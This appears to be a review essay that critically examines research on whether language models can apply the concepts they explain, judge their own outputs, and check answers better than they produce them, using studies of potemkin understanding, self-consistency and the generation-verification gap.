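Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of the models' mistakes instead of human scores. In one, GPT-4o correctly said that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when given sides of 7 and 2, it chose an impossible length for the third side, although any number between 5 and 9 would have worked. These examples are convincing, but they don't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers selected them as mistakes people would not make, and the triangle rule isn't one of the 32 concepts.

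The study also can't show whether models that define a concept correctly apply it better than models that don't. Only about 13 definitions were incorrect, too few to reliably compare error rates after correct and incorrect definitions.

These objections are weakest against the game-classification results. Economics students wrote the examples, the models only had to say yes or no, and there were no extra conditions. The models had defined the concepts correctly, yet they got 21% of these questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some people would misread a payoff table now and then, but a student who did so this often would probably not convince an examiner that they understood the concepts.

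### Adding examples to the definition

A teacher who doubts that a definition is enough can also ask a student to judge a few examples. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by requiring models to define a concept correctly and classify up to four examples correctly. They then counted the concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions correctly. By this standard, models understood 19% of the concepts when only a correct definition was required, and 40% when four correct classifications were required too. They excluded models that classified no better than chance.

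The researchers call this a modest gain, but ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. If errors were independent and equally likely for every concept, a model would need to get 91% of single questions right to meet that standard about 40% of the time, and 85% right to meet it 19% of the time. A tester could therefore learn something useful about a model from the four examples. They were still far from a guarantee, since models that had passed the larger test made at least one mistake in the next ten questions 60% of the time.

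### Whether models agree with themselves

Two further measures compare a model's answers with each other, so they don't need human graders. For these, Mancoridis and colleagues added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini.

To measure what they call *incoherence*, the researchers have a model write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they show the model each one and ask whether it is an example. The score is twice the percentage of cases in which the model's answer conflicts with what it was asked to write.

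The other measure starts with a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. Then it grades both versions without being told which is which. The score is twice the percentage of wrong grades. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected this answer when grading it.

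| Model | Incoherence | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| All nine models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The two measures rank the models very differently. o3-mini was almost never inconsistent about its own examples, but it gave the wrong grade about a third of the time. Claude 3.5 was among the worst models on incoherence and the best on self-grading. Across all nine models, the two rankings are weakly negatively correlated (about −0.36), so the measures can't both be good indicators of how well a model understands concepts in general.

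Mancoridis and colleagues describe the self-grading score as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that whenever a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and that the score misses some mistakes because the model approves a wrong answer. But a model can grade wrongly without misunderstanding the concept. The prompt told the model to approve an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so it might reject a correct answer because of one loosely worded step. When it tries to add an error, it may also produce a version that is still correct, and then be marked wrong for approving it. The score is twice the share of wrong grades, so the overall score of 0.62 means that 31% of grades were wrong. A model that approved everything would score 1, as badly as one that guessed, even if all its original answers were correct.

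Incoherence is easier to interpret because disputes about labels cannot explain it. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers in 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 did so in 52% of the game-theory cases, slightly more than random answering would produce. However, a model that consistently applies the wrong rule gets a perfect score on this measure.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. Queloz and Beckmann are more cautious about GPT-4o's rhyme mistake. The model may have lacked the right circuitry, failed to use it, or misapplied it, or it may have applied it correctly before another process overrode the result. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the case may be one of "polyphonic" understanding, in which several processes compete, rather than an illusion of understanding.

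Even allowing for these criticisms, a correct definition from one of these models did not guarantee that it could use the concept. The criticisms do weaken the claim that potemkins are "ubiquitous". Without human scores, nobody knows how many of the failures are potemkins, and Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, though it had at most eleven attempts at each task. The claim that these results invalidate existing benchmarks is also too strong. The main experiment tested what can be inferred from a single definition, but benchmarks usually contain many questions. Four extra questions were enough to double the proportion of concepts that models understood.

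### Testing models on their own explanations

*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) asked models questions about their own explanations. It took 20 concepts from each of the 14 fields in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview, wrote a detailed explanation of each concept. Each model then used its explanation to write multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and three paraphrases of each question. Finally, it answered all the questions without seeing the explanation.

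The models did worse on these questions than on MMLU-Pro, and the drop was larger in fields where their MMLU-Pro scores were high, such as biology and psychology. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that there is a significant gap between how well models explain concepts and how well they answer questions about them.

The experiment doesn't really show this, because it compares scores on two sets of questions and nobody graded the explanations. The new questions may just have been harder, since several options could be correct at once. A sample question about graph theory has ten options, five of them correct. GPT-4o chose exactly those five, but a model that missed one would presumably have got the question wrong. The answer keys may also contain mistakes, because the models wrote them. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro acknowledge that a low score can come from a faulty explanation, a badly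 written question or a wrong answer, but the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The larger drop in the easier fields may be mostly a statistical effect. Scores on the two tests were only moderately correlated (*r* = 0.36), and when two tests are loosely related, the highest scores on the first tend to fall the most on the second. With this correlation, one set of scores accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other, which is weak support for the paper's suggestion that developers could use the method to rank models without an outside test.

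The results for paraphrased questions are more informative, because they don't depend on the answer key. If a model gives *u* different answers to *n* versions of a question, its consistency score is

1 − (*u* − 1) / *n*.

With four versions of a question, the score is 1 if all the answers are the same and 0.25 if they are all different. (The paper gives the minimum as 0, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.97 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.85. Any inconsistency lowers a question's score by at least 0.25, so Claude changed its answer on at most 12% of the questions and Gemini on at most 60%. So for most of these models, rewording a question rarely changed the answer.

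### Describing a procedure and getting it wrong

The clearest example of the split between explaining a concept and applying it may be a question about decimals. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Both said that 9.11 was greater. Claude argued that 90 hundredths is greater than 11 hundredths, which actually shows that 9.9 is greater, and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. GPT-4o mentioned software version numbers, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

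When asked how to compare decimals, both models correctly said to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used the same two numbers as its example and rightly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to the way language models represent symbols and learn from text. On this view, a model learns to describe a procedure and to carry it out as separate patterns, and nothing in its training makes it follow the description when it carries out the procedure. Zhang expects the problem to persist in larger models unless developers change the models' basic design.

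Claude's worked example counts against the strongest version of this claim. The model applied the procedure correctly to 9.9 and 9.11 when it wrote out the steps as part of an explanation, but went wrong when it had to answer directly. This suggests that the model had the ability, but that the form of the question determined whether it used it. A theoretical result that Zhang cites supports this interpretation. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which restricts the problems it can solve when it answers directly. But with *T* intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that a logic circuit of size *T* can solve.

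Zhang accepts that such steps help but regards them as a workaround that doesn't fix the problem. The paper's main argument is about models without outside tools or explicit reasoning steps. If writing out the steps first lets a model compare decimals correctly, the user still gets the right answer. People who do long division on paper work around a similar limit.

### Succeeding for the wrong reason

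A model can also do something well and explain it badly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, looked for both this mismatch and its reverse in Claude Opus 4.5 and checked the results with GPT-5.2. The model had ten rounds to improve a computer system. In each round it looked at measurements, proposed an explanation of what was holding the system back, chose a change and saw the effect. These were subject explanations rather than self-explanations, because they were about the computer system.

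In one task, the model had to make ten small programs run faster by giving instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. It had access only to rough indicators of what the processor was doing. In the other task, it adjusted the settings used to train a small image-recognition network and had direct access to the size of the network's errors and the stability of its training.

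| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that correctly predicted the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model proposed processing several values at once to reduce how often the processor had to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of those fetches barely changed from 22.2%, so something else must have caused the improvement. In the network task, by contrast, the model correctly recognised that a change of training method had made the training unstable. It tried to fix this by limiting the size of each adjustment, but the network's error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

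Chacón Sartori suggests the model relied on different sources in the two tasks. Programmers have written about compiler settings for decades, so a model can learn advice that works without being able to tell why it works in a given case. In the network task, the measurements made the problem fairly easy to diagnose but didn't show the best remedy.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the tasks differed in many other ways. For example, the model could choose from 12 changes in one and 24 in the other. Another problem is that an explanation counted as correct if the measurement moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori estimates that the percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points. The 72% seems especially uncertain, because the average success rate never exceeded 33% in a further experiment that varied how many earlier rounds the model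 could see.

Even so, success can mislead, as it did with the program that sped up for an unknown reason. The model gave a confident but false explanation, while the mechanic who could only say that the fuel pump sounded wrong at least offered no theory. Someone who took the faster program as proof of the model's explanation would have come to believe something false about the processor.

A model can also understand a subject well but explain it poorly. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work out the laws of an invented world in which force equals mass times velocity, instead of mass times acceleration. GPT-5.5 found the right rules in all five of its trials, but its explanations were repetitive and disorganised in three of them. A Gemini model went back to the law from real physics in four of five trials, even though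 the observations contradicted it. Fifteen trials are too few to rank the models, but because the law was invented, no model could have memorised an explanation of it.

### Newer models and written-out reasoning

Nobody appears to have repeated the tests of Mancoridis and colleagues on models released in 2026. The 2025 failure rates come from models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones, so the current rates are unknown. However, the theory-of-mind study from October 2026 still found a gap between explaining a concept and applying it.

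In their 2025 study, Mancoridis and colleagues tested two models from the same developer, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Comparing them gives a first indication of whether written-out reasoning helps. R1 misclassified only 9% of the game-theory examples, compared with 24% for V3, and it disagreed with its own examples less often. But it was no better at generating examples, and it failed more often at editing them (52% against 36%). The two models may also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain these results.

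*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a cleaner comparison, in which the same six models counted letters with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised their accuracy from 80.3% to 99.3%, and no model did worse on any item. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The models didn't have to explain anything, so this doesn't test the gap between explaining a concept and applying it. But some failures to apply a definition, such as a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, are partly counting errors, and reasoning could well prevent those.

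Reasoning seems to help most when a model can follow a definite rule step by step. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was better at recognising acceptable answers than at listing them, and that reasoning closed this gap on tasks where the model could follow a rule.

Models are less reliable when they have to notice that something is missing. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether they were correct. One altered definition said that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure has to be in the primary component. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. The paper doesn't conclude that reasoning always makes models worse at the task, but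 in some cases a reasoning model pointed out the problem in its notes and then approved the definition anyway.

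## Whether models can recognise and answer questions about what they produce

Another way to test whether a model understands its own explanations is to have it pick a good answer out of several like those it writes, or answer questions about a passage it has just produced. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tried both with the strongest models of the time. They suspected that models can learn to produce expert-like text without being able to understand it, whereas people nearly always need some basic understanding first.

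### A claim about models compared with people

Let *g* be a score for generating answers on a task *t*, and *u* a score on a test of understanding for the same task. The hypothesis is

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, if people and a model are equally good at producing answers, the people will do clearly better on the test of understanding.

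The hypothesis is that models are worse at choosing answers than people who generate answers equally well. It can hold even if models choose answers better than they generate them, although the paper's subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", may suggest otherwise. Suppose a model and a group of people both write acceptable summaries 60% of the time. If the model picks the right summary from a list 80% of the time and the people do so 95% of the time, the hypothesis holds.

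The image results are similar. The image generator Midjourney produced a picture that matched the prompt for 63–85% of prompts, depending on the set. One version of the image-matching model CLIP chose the better of two pictures 79–86% of the time, compared with 93–100% for people. West and colleagues count this as support because they assume that most people couldn't draw as well as Midjourney, but Midjourney and CLIP are separate programs.

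### Choosing the right answer

In the *selective* test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did two versions of each task. For instance, a model wrote a summary of a news article in one version and chose the correct summary from a set of candidates in the other. The 13 datasets covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, everyday reasoning and judging what follows from a statement.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether the models' answers were acceptable. They also judged the datasets' human-written reference answers, which gave the human score for generating. Workers answered the multiple-choice version themselves to give the human score for choosing. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model matched or beat people at generating but did worse than them at choosing. Both models did so on 7 of those datasets.

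The human scores are a weak point because the hypothesis is about what the same people can do, but different people wrote the reference answers and took the multiple-choice test. Some reference answers also showed little attempt at good writing. For a sample question about why Austin had a drink at a bar after a rough day at work, the reference answer is "Settle down", while the answer beside it is two long sentences about stress and relief. Workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human ones, partly for their length and elegance, which may also have raised the models' scores for generating.

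The workers also had an advantage at choosing, because the human score is the majority vote of three workers, and the paper describes no such vote for the models. If each worker were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Voting alone could therefore explain a small shortfall by the models on one dataset.

Generating and choosing are also scored on different scales. The generating score is the share of answers that workers accept, and a question may have many acceptable answers. The choosing score is the share of questions for which the one answer marked correct is picked, and guessing gets some of these right. A model that scores 95% at generating and 80% at choosing is therefore not necessarily worse at choosing. The hypothesis avoids this problem by comparing people with models on each scale separately. Testing it still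 requires a measure of generating that distinguishes good writers from adequate ones, and a yes-or-no judgement can't do that once nearly every answer is acceptable.

The largest gap appeared when West and colleagues made the wrong options harder to rule out. On XSUM, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries, GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were summaries of unrelated articles. To create harder options, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in the article with others of the same kind from the same article, and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. With these options, GPT-4 chose correctly only 19% of the time, while people remained accurate.

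So GPT-4 was choosing between a summary by a person and summaries in its own style that contained a subtle error. With fewer than five options, 19% is worse than guessing, which would suggest that something drew GPT-4 towards the wrong summaries, perhaps partly a preference for its own style. Such a preference doesn't fully excuse the result, since the crowd workers often liked GPT-4's style too and still found the errors. But the researchers built such options for only two datasets, and the fall was much smaller on the other one.

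### Answering questions about its own text

In the *interrogative* test, the model writes a text and then answers multiple-choice questions about it with the text still in view. For XSUM, it wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to choose the best summary of that article. For a dialogue dataset, it wrote the conversation leading up to a given line and then had to pick the line that came next. West and colleagues kept only texts that people had judged correct.

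Both models made frequent errors, and people answered the same questions about the models' texts more accurately, which is good evidence that the questions could be answered. West and colleagues did not measure how well people answer questions about their own texts. They assumed that people would be nearly perfect, which seems safe for a short paragraph that the writer can reread.

The researchers also give examples from GPT-4's stories. In one, three friends who dream of building a house spend years "sketching designs", but when asked how many times Bob, the architect, sketched the house, GPT-4 answered "once". Another example is less convincing. The story mentions the walls and roof before the plumbing, and GPT-4 inferred that the plumbing came later. The researchers marked this wrong because builders usually put in the plumbing first, but the order isn't clear from the story. They deliberately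 collected questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so these examples can't show how often it fails.

A further experiment tested GPT-4 on writing under strict formal rules. One prompt asked for a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 often broke such rules, but it was often better at judging whether its text obeyed them. West and colleagues suggest that precise rules are easy to check but hard to follow when writing. Nobody measured how people do at the same tasks, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. It does show that the gap between writing and judging depends on the task.

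West and colleagues point to training as the cause, because it encourages understanding only as far as it helps a model reproduce text. A model is also trained on far more text than any person has read. Reading Wikipedia alone would take a person over 32 years. The model may therefore be able to adapt an existing answer more often than a person can.

### Whether a model stands by its own answers

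In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a similar case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then judged the same answer to be wrong. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often this happens. Unlike West and colleagues, they compared the model only with itself, much as Mancoridis and colleagues do in their incoherence measure.

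A model that approved every answer could seem perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Li and colleagues asked the model for both correct and incorrect answers on some tasks, and counted it as consistent if it approved the answers it had given as correct and rejected those it had given as incorrect. On other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. In both cases, a model that ignored the content would score about 50%.

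When asked to generate an answer and then judge whether it was correct, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 79%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. GPT-4 was consistent about 95% of the time on trivia questions but 62% on a puzzle in which it had to change one number in an equation to reach a given result. For example, replacing the 4 with a 1 in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 changes the result to the required 52.

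When a model's judgement of its text is inconsistent with what it was asked to write, the error may lie in either the writing or the judgement. In one task, the model had to write as a supporter of gun control who has been told to write about the benefits of the right to bear arms. If it just praised that right, and then correctly judged that the text sounded like an opponent of gun control, it counted as inconsistent even though only the writing was at fault. GPT-4 scored 52% on this task, so its low average partly reflects trouble staying in character.

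Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own answers and judgements, keeping only the pairs that agreed, so they needed no answer key. After three rounds, the model was consistent 94% of the time. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, brought no improvement. The model also became more consistent on writing styles and sets of questions that it hadn't met in this training. Its accuracy improved by about 14 percentage points for producing answers and by less for judging them.

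Because the training supplied no new facts, some of Alpaca's contradictions must have come from failing to use what it had already learned. But a model can agree with itself more often while becoming less accurate. On the equation puzzle, consistency rose from 82% after the first round to 97% after the third, while the share of correct solutions fell from 63% to 48%.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) later set a stricter standard in *RankAlign*. They tested whether a model's scores as a producer and as a judge correlated across all the candidate answers, instead of checking only the answer it gave. They found large gaps, which a new training method reduced by 31.8% on average.

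That standard has a flaw, which Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, set out to correct. A model asked for a noble gas will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", because people mention helium far more often. It may still judge both to be correct. The low probability of "oganesson" reflects how rare the word is and is no sign of misunderstanding. The researchers therefore subtract the tendency to produce the same answer when the model is asked for a wrong one:

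corrected score = log *P*(answer | asked for a correct answer) − log *P*(answer | asked for an incorrect answer)

The numbers in this table are made up to show the effect.

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for something else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 40% | 0.4% | 100 |
| Oganesson | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| Hydrogen | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |

The uncorrected probabilities rank hydrogen, which isn't a noble gas, above oganesson. The corrected score is the logarithm of the ratio, which is equal for the two correct answers and much lower for hydrogen.

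In a test on naming members of categories, this correction raised the probability that a right answer outscored a wrong one from 0.67 to 0.81 for one of Google's Gemma models, without any training. Part of the apparent gap between producing and judging therefore came from how researchers measured it. Training the models to align the corrected scores usually helped further. On a test of following instructions, this training raised the same probability for the Gemma model from 0.78 to 0.85, whereas Li and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.59. Li and colleagues' method did better, however, with a Qwen model on programming tasks. These figures describe how models rank ready-made answers, and the study doesn't show that the answers models write improve.

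### Models from 2025 and 2026

West and colleagues compared people and models at both producing and choosing responses. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, though researchers have tested parts of it, mostly without human scores. The hypothesis therefore remains open for current models, but the newer results are relevant to the common interpretation that models are better at producing than at recognising.

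In 2024, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a first one. More recent work often finds that models judge answers better than they produce them. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as producers and judges on the same items. In one task, a model had to choose between words such as "the" and "a" to complete a story, or judge whether a completed sentence was appropriate. In another, it had to fill in a colour so that a conclusion followed from some statements, or judge whether a given conclusion followed. Many models were clearly better judges than producers.

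Part of the advantage may come from the format. A guess about whether a conclusion follows is right half the time, but a guess at a colour is right less often. The comparison is fairer for the choice between "the" and "a", because both versions of that task have two options. In a third task, which only three older models took, the producers had to detect the false assumption in a question, while the judges were told what it was.

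Sieker and Zarrieß also compared how often a model produced a correct answer on items it had judged correctly and on items it had judged wrongly. Correct judgements did not reliably predict correct answers on the same item, so a good score as a judge is weak evidence that a model will write well.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment with science questions that contained a mistake. When models were asked only to answer the questions, GPT-4 was the only one that noticed more than 30% of the mistakes. Models did much better when the prompt asked directly whether the question was faulty, but a hint alone did not close the gap. A doctor who needs a model to notice a drug interaction without being asked faces a similar problem.

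Systems that handle both text and images allow a better version of the image test, because one model can do both jobs. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that a model could answer either in words or with a picture. Most models did better in words. Bagel, an open model, answered 88% of questions about world knowledge correctly in words and 59% with pictures. On instructions for editing an image, it did better with pictures, getting 76% correct compared with 59% in words. The researchers also found that teaching a model a new fact in one form often had little effect on its answers in the other.

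None of this refutes the hypothesis, because people also often understand more than they can produce. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 children in which comprehension typically came before production. Models could share this pattern and still be worse at judging than people who write equally well.

The closest recent counterpart to the interrogative test uses computer code. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) had five models write programs and then predict the programs' output without running them. They kept only problems that all five models had solved correctly.

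| Model | Short exercises (HumanEval) | Contest problems (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 57.3% |
| o1, low effort | 96.1% | 61.6% |
| o1, high effort | 97.4% | 64.0% |

The reasoning models (R1 and o1) did best on both sets, and their scores on the short exercises were nearly perfect. The contest scores understate how well the models predicted individual outputs, because a program counted only if the model predicted its output correctly for every input, and there were nearly 15 inputs per program. If errors were independent, o1's 64% would correspond to about 97% for a single input. There are no human scores here either. A programmer tracing 15 runs by hand would probably make a mistake, so for code we can't assume that people answer questions about their own work almost perfectly.

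Every model predicted its own programs better than the other models' programs. On the short exercises, DeepSeek-V3 correctly predicted 85.5% of its own programs but only 49–55% of those by the other four, although all the programs worked. Questions about a model's own output may therefore overstate how well it understands equally good work by others. Training can improve this skill. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, taught models to trace a program's execution step by step, which also made them better at solving contest problems.

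Recognising a good answer is different from recognising one's own. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance at identifying which of ten models had written a text. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, most usually said no. This reveals little about whether they understood the text, since a person can understand an old email without recognising it as their own.

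The way people use pronouns doesn't quite match the way they interpret them, for example after a verb like "admired" in "Tom admired Sarah because". Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, found that some models show the same mismatch, larger ones more often, though the result depended on the wording of the prompt. In this narrow case at least, producing and understanding language can be related in a model much as they are in people.

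## Whether checking an answer is easier for a model than producing one

Many of the models that Sieker and Zarrieß tested judged answers better than they produced them. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. Developers use it by having a model write several answers to a question, check each one and keep those it approves. This improves the results only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

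### Facts, computations and taste

According to *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), the gap between producing an answer and checking one takes at least three forms. The *factual* gap concerns single facts. For example, a model may answer "London" when asked for the capital of France, but say yes when asked whether Paris is the capital. People can similarly fail to recall a name but pick it from a list.

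The *computational* gap arises when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Multiplying 101 by 103 is quicker than finding the two prime numbers whose product is 10,403. The *aesthetic* gap concerns quality. A reader may recognise that a sonnet is far better than anything they could write, without being able to say what makes it good.

Researchers can study the gap between checking and producing answers most precisely for facts, because a fact has a definite answer and they can control which sentences teach it to a model. Skill at computation, by contrast, comes from many scattered examples, and judgements of quality have no agreed answer. Most explanations combine all three. An account of why iron rusts contains facts about oxygen and water, a chain of inferences, and choices about what to mention first. A gap on isolated facts therefore doesn't show a similar gap on explanations.

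### Measuring the gap on facts

Davidson and colleagues measure generation by *G*, the average probability that a model gives the correct answer. For verification, they combine the probability *a* that it accepts a correct answer with the probability *r* that it rejects an incorrect one:

*V* = (1 − α) × *a* + α × *r*

Here α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. A model could score well by always giving the more common verdict, so they subtract what that strategy would earn:

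*V*′ = *V* − max(α, 1 − α)

Their example uses basketball games from around 2013. GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time, and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If half of the proposed scores are wrong, *V* is 0.84 and *V*′ is 0.34. If only a tenth are wrong, *V* is 0.81 and *V*′ is −0.09. So a fan who remembers nine out of ten scores correctly would be right more often by trusting their memory than by following the model's verdicts.

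Suppose two fans disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to check their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the correct score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong score 2.4% of the time, both scores about 10% of the time, and neither about 18% of the time.

The corrected score *V*′ can't exceed 0.5 when half of the candidates are wrong, so it can't be compared directly with *G*. Dividing it by that maximum gives 0.68, which is the share of scores the model would have to know to do as well as it did if it guessed on the rest. By this measure the gap is 18 percentage points, not the 34 points between 0.50 and 0.84. The adjustment assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses, as Mancoridis and colleagues do when they double error rates.

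How well a model checks answers also depends on which wrong answers it is shown. A model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London", so a tester can widen the gap between checking and producing by choosing less plausible wrong answers.

Davidson and colleagues also define a version for models that check their own answers. In that version α is 1 − *G*, the model's own error rate, and the gap is *V* − *G*. This version has no correction for guessing, so a model that knew nothing, got every answer wrong and rejected them all would get the largest possible gap.

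### How the gap opens and closes during training

To control what models had read, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and used them to train eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. The training text contained only statements. The researchers asked questions after training, and they phrased each request for a verdict both ways ("is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?") so that a model couldn't do well just by agreeing.

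All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. At one stage a model could judge facts well above chance but produce almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout training in the smaller Phi model. The prediction error that training reduces fell steadily, so developers who watched only that number would not have noticed the gap.

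The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to check them declined slowly and levelled off. Part of this difference arises because guessing alone scores 50% on checking and almost nothing on producing. But guessing can't explain why checking accuracy levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

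In the last experiment, the researchers changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It is not surprising, because none of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong. For some facts, accepting both answers isn't a mistake, since a disease can have two cures, but for the maximum dose of a drug it would be a serious one. A model could correctly explain the current limit and still approve a prescription based on the previous one.

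### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Nobody outside the companies can control what commercial models are trained on, so Davidson and colleagues asked about facts that people write about more or less often: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Models could neither produce nor check the most obscure items, such as old lottery numbers. They could check better-covered items but not reliably produce them, and could do both for the best-covered ones. The training experiments showed the same order.

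The averages over all three subjects are less clear. The first two columns below come from Davidson and colleagues. The last column applies the adjustment from the basketball example, here 2*V* − 1.

| Model | Answers produced correctly | Verdicts correct | Verdicts, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% |
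| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

For five of the six models, the adjusted score is within four points of the share of answers produced correctly. Most of the average gap may therefore exist only because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. But the 2013 basketball scores show a gap even after the adjustment. The averages can hide such gaps because they mix years in which a model had nearly all the answers with years in which it had none. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest unadjusted gap, 39 points, although its verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. It declined to answer many of the open questions, but no model ever declined to give a verdict.

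Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium hardly helped. It still produced 45% of the answers. It accepted more of the correct candidates (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (61%, down from 64%), so the change mainly made it more likely to accept any candidate. In one response about a lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers without using any knowledge of the draw, because it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually match the dataset they come from.

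Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in these models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. An old answer may be lingering, but a simpler explanation is that a song at number four last week is probably near number four this week, which makes it a more plausible wrong answer. The simpler explanation fits Gemini 3 Flash better, since its errors involved past and future weeks about equally, while GPT 5.4's leaned towards past weeks.

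### Checking mathematics

A proof is closer to an explanation than a basketball score is, because each step has to give a reason for the next. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it was unjustified or built on an earlier mistake, and accepted 58% of the steps. Each model then graded its own solutions and, on all but a few problems, graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

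A model that approved every step would get the same score for grading as for writing, because its approvals would be right only when the steps were. To score higher at grading, a model must reject more bad steps than good ones. The three models met this low standard.

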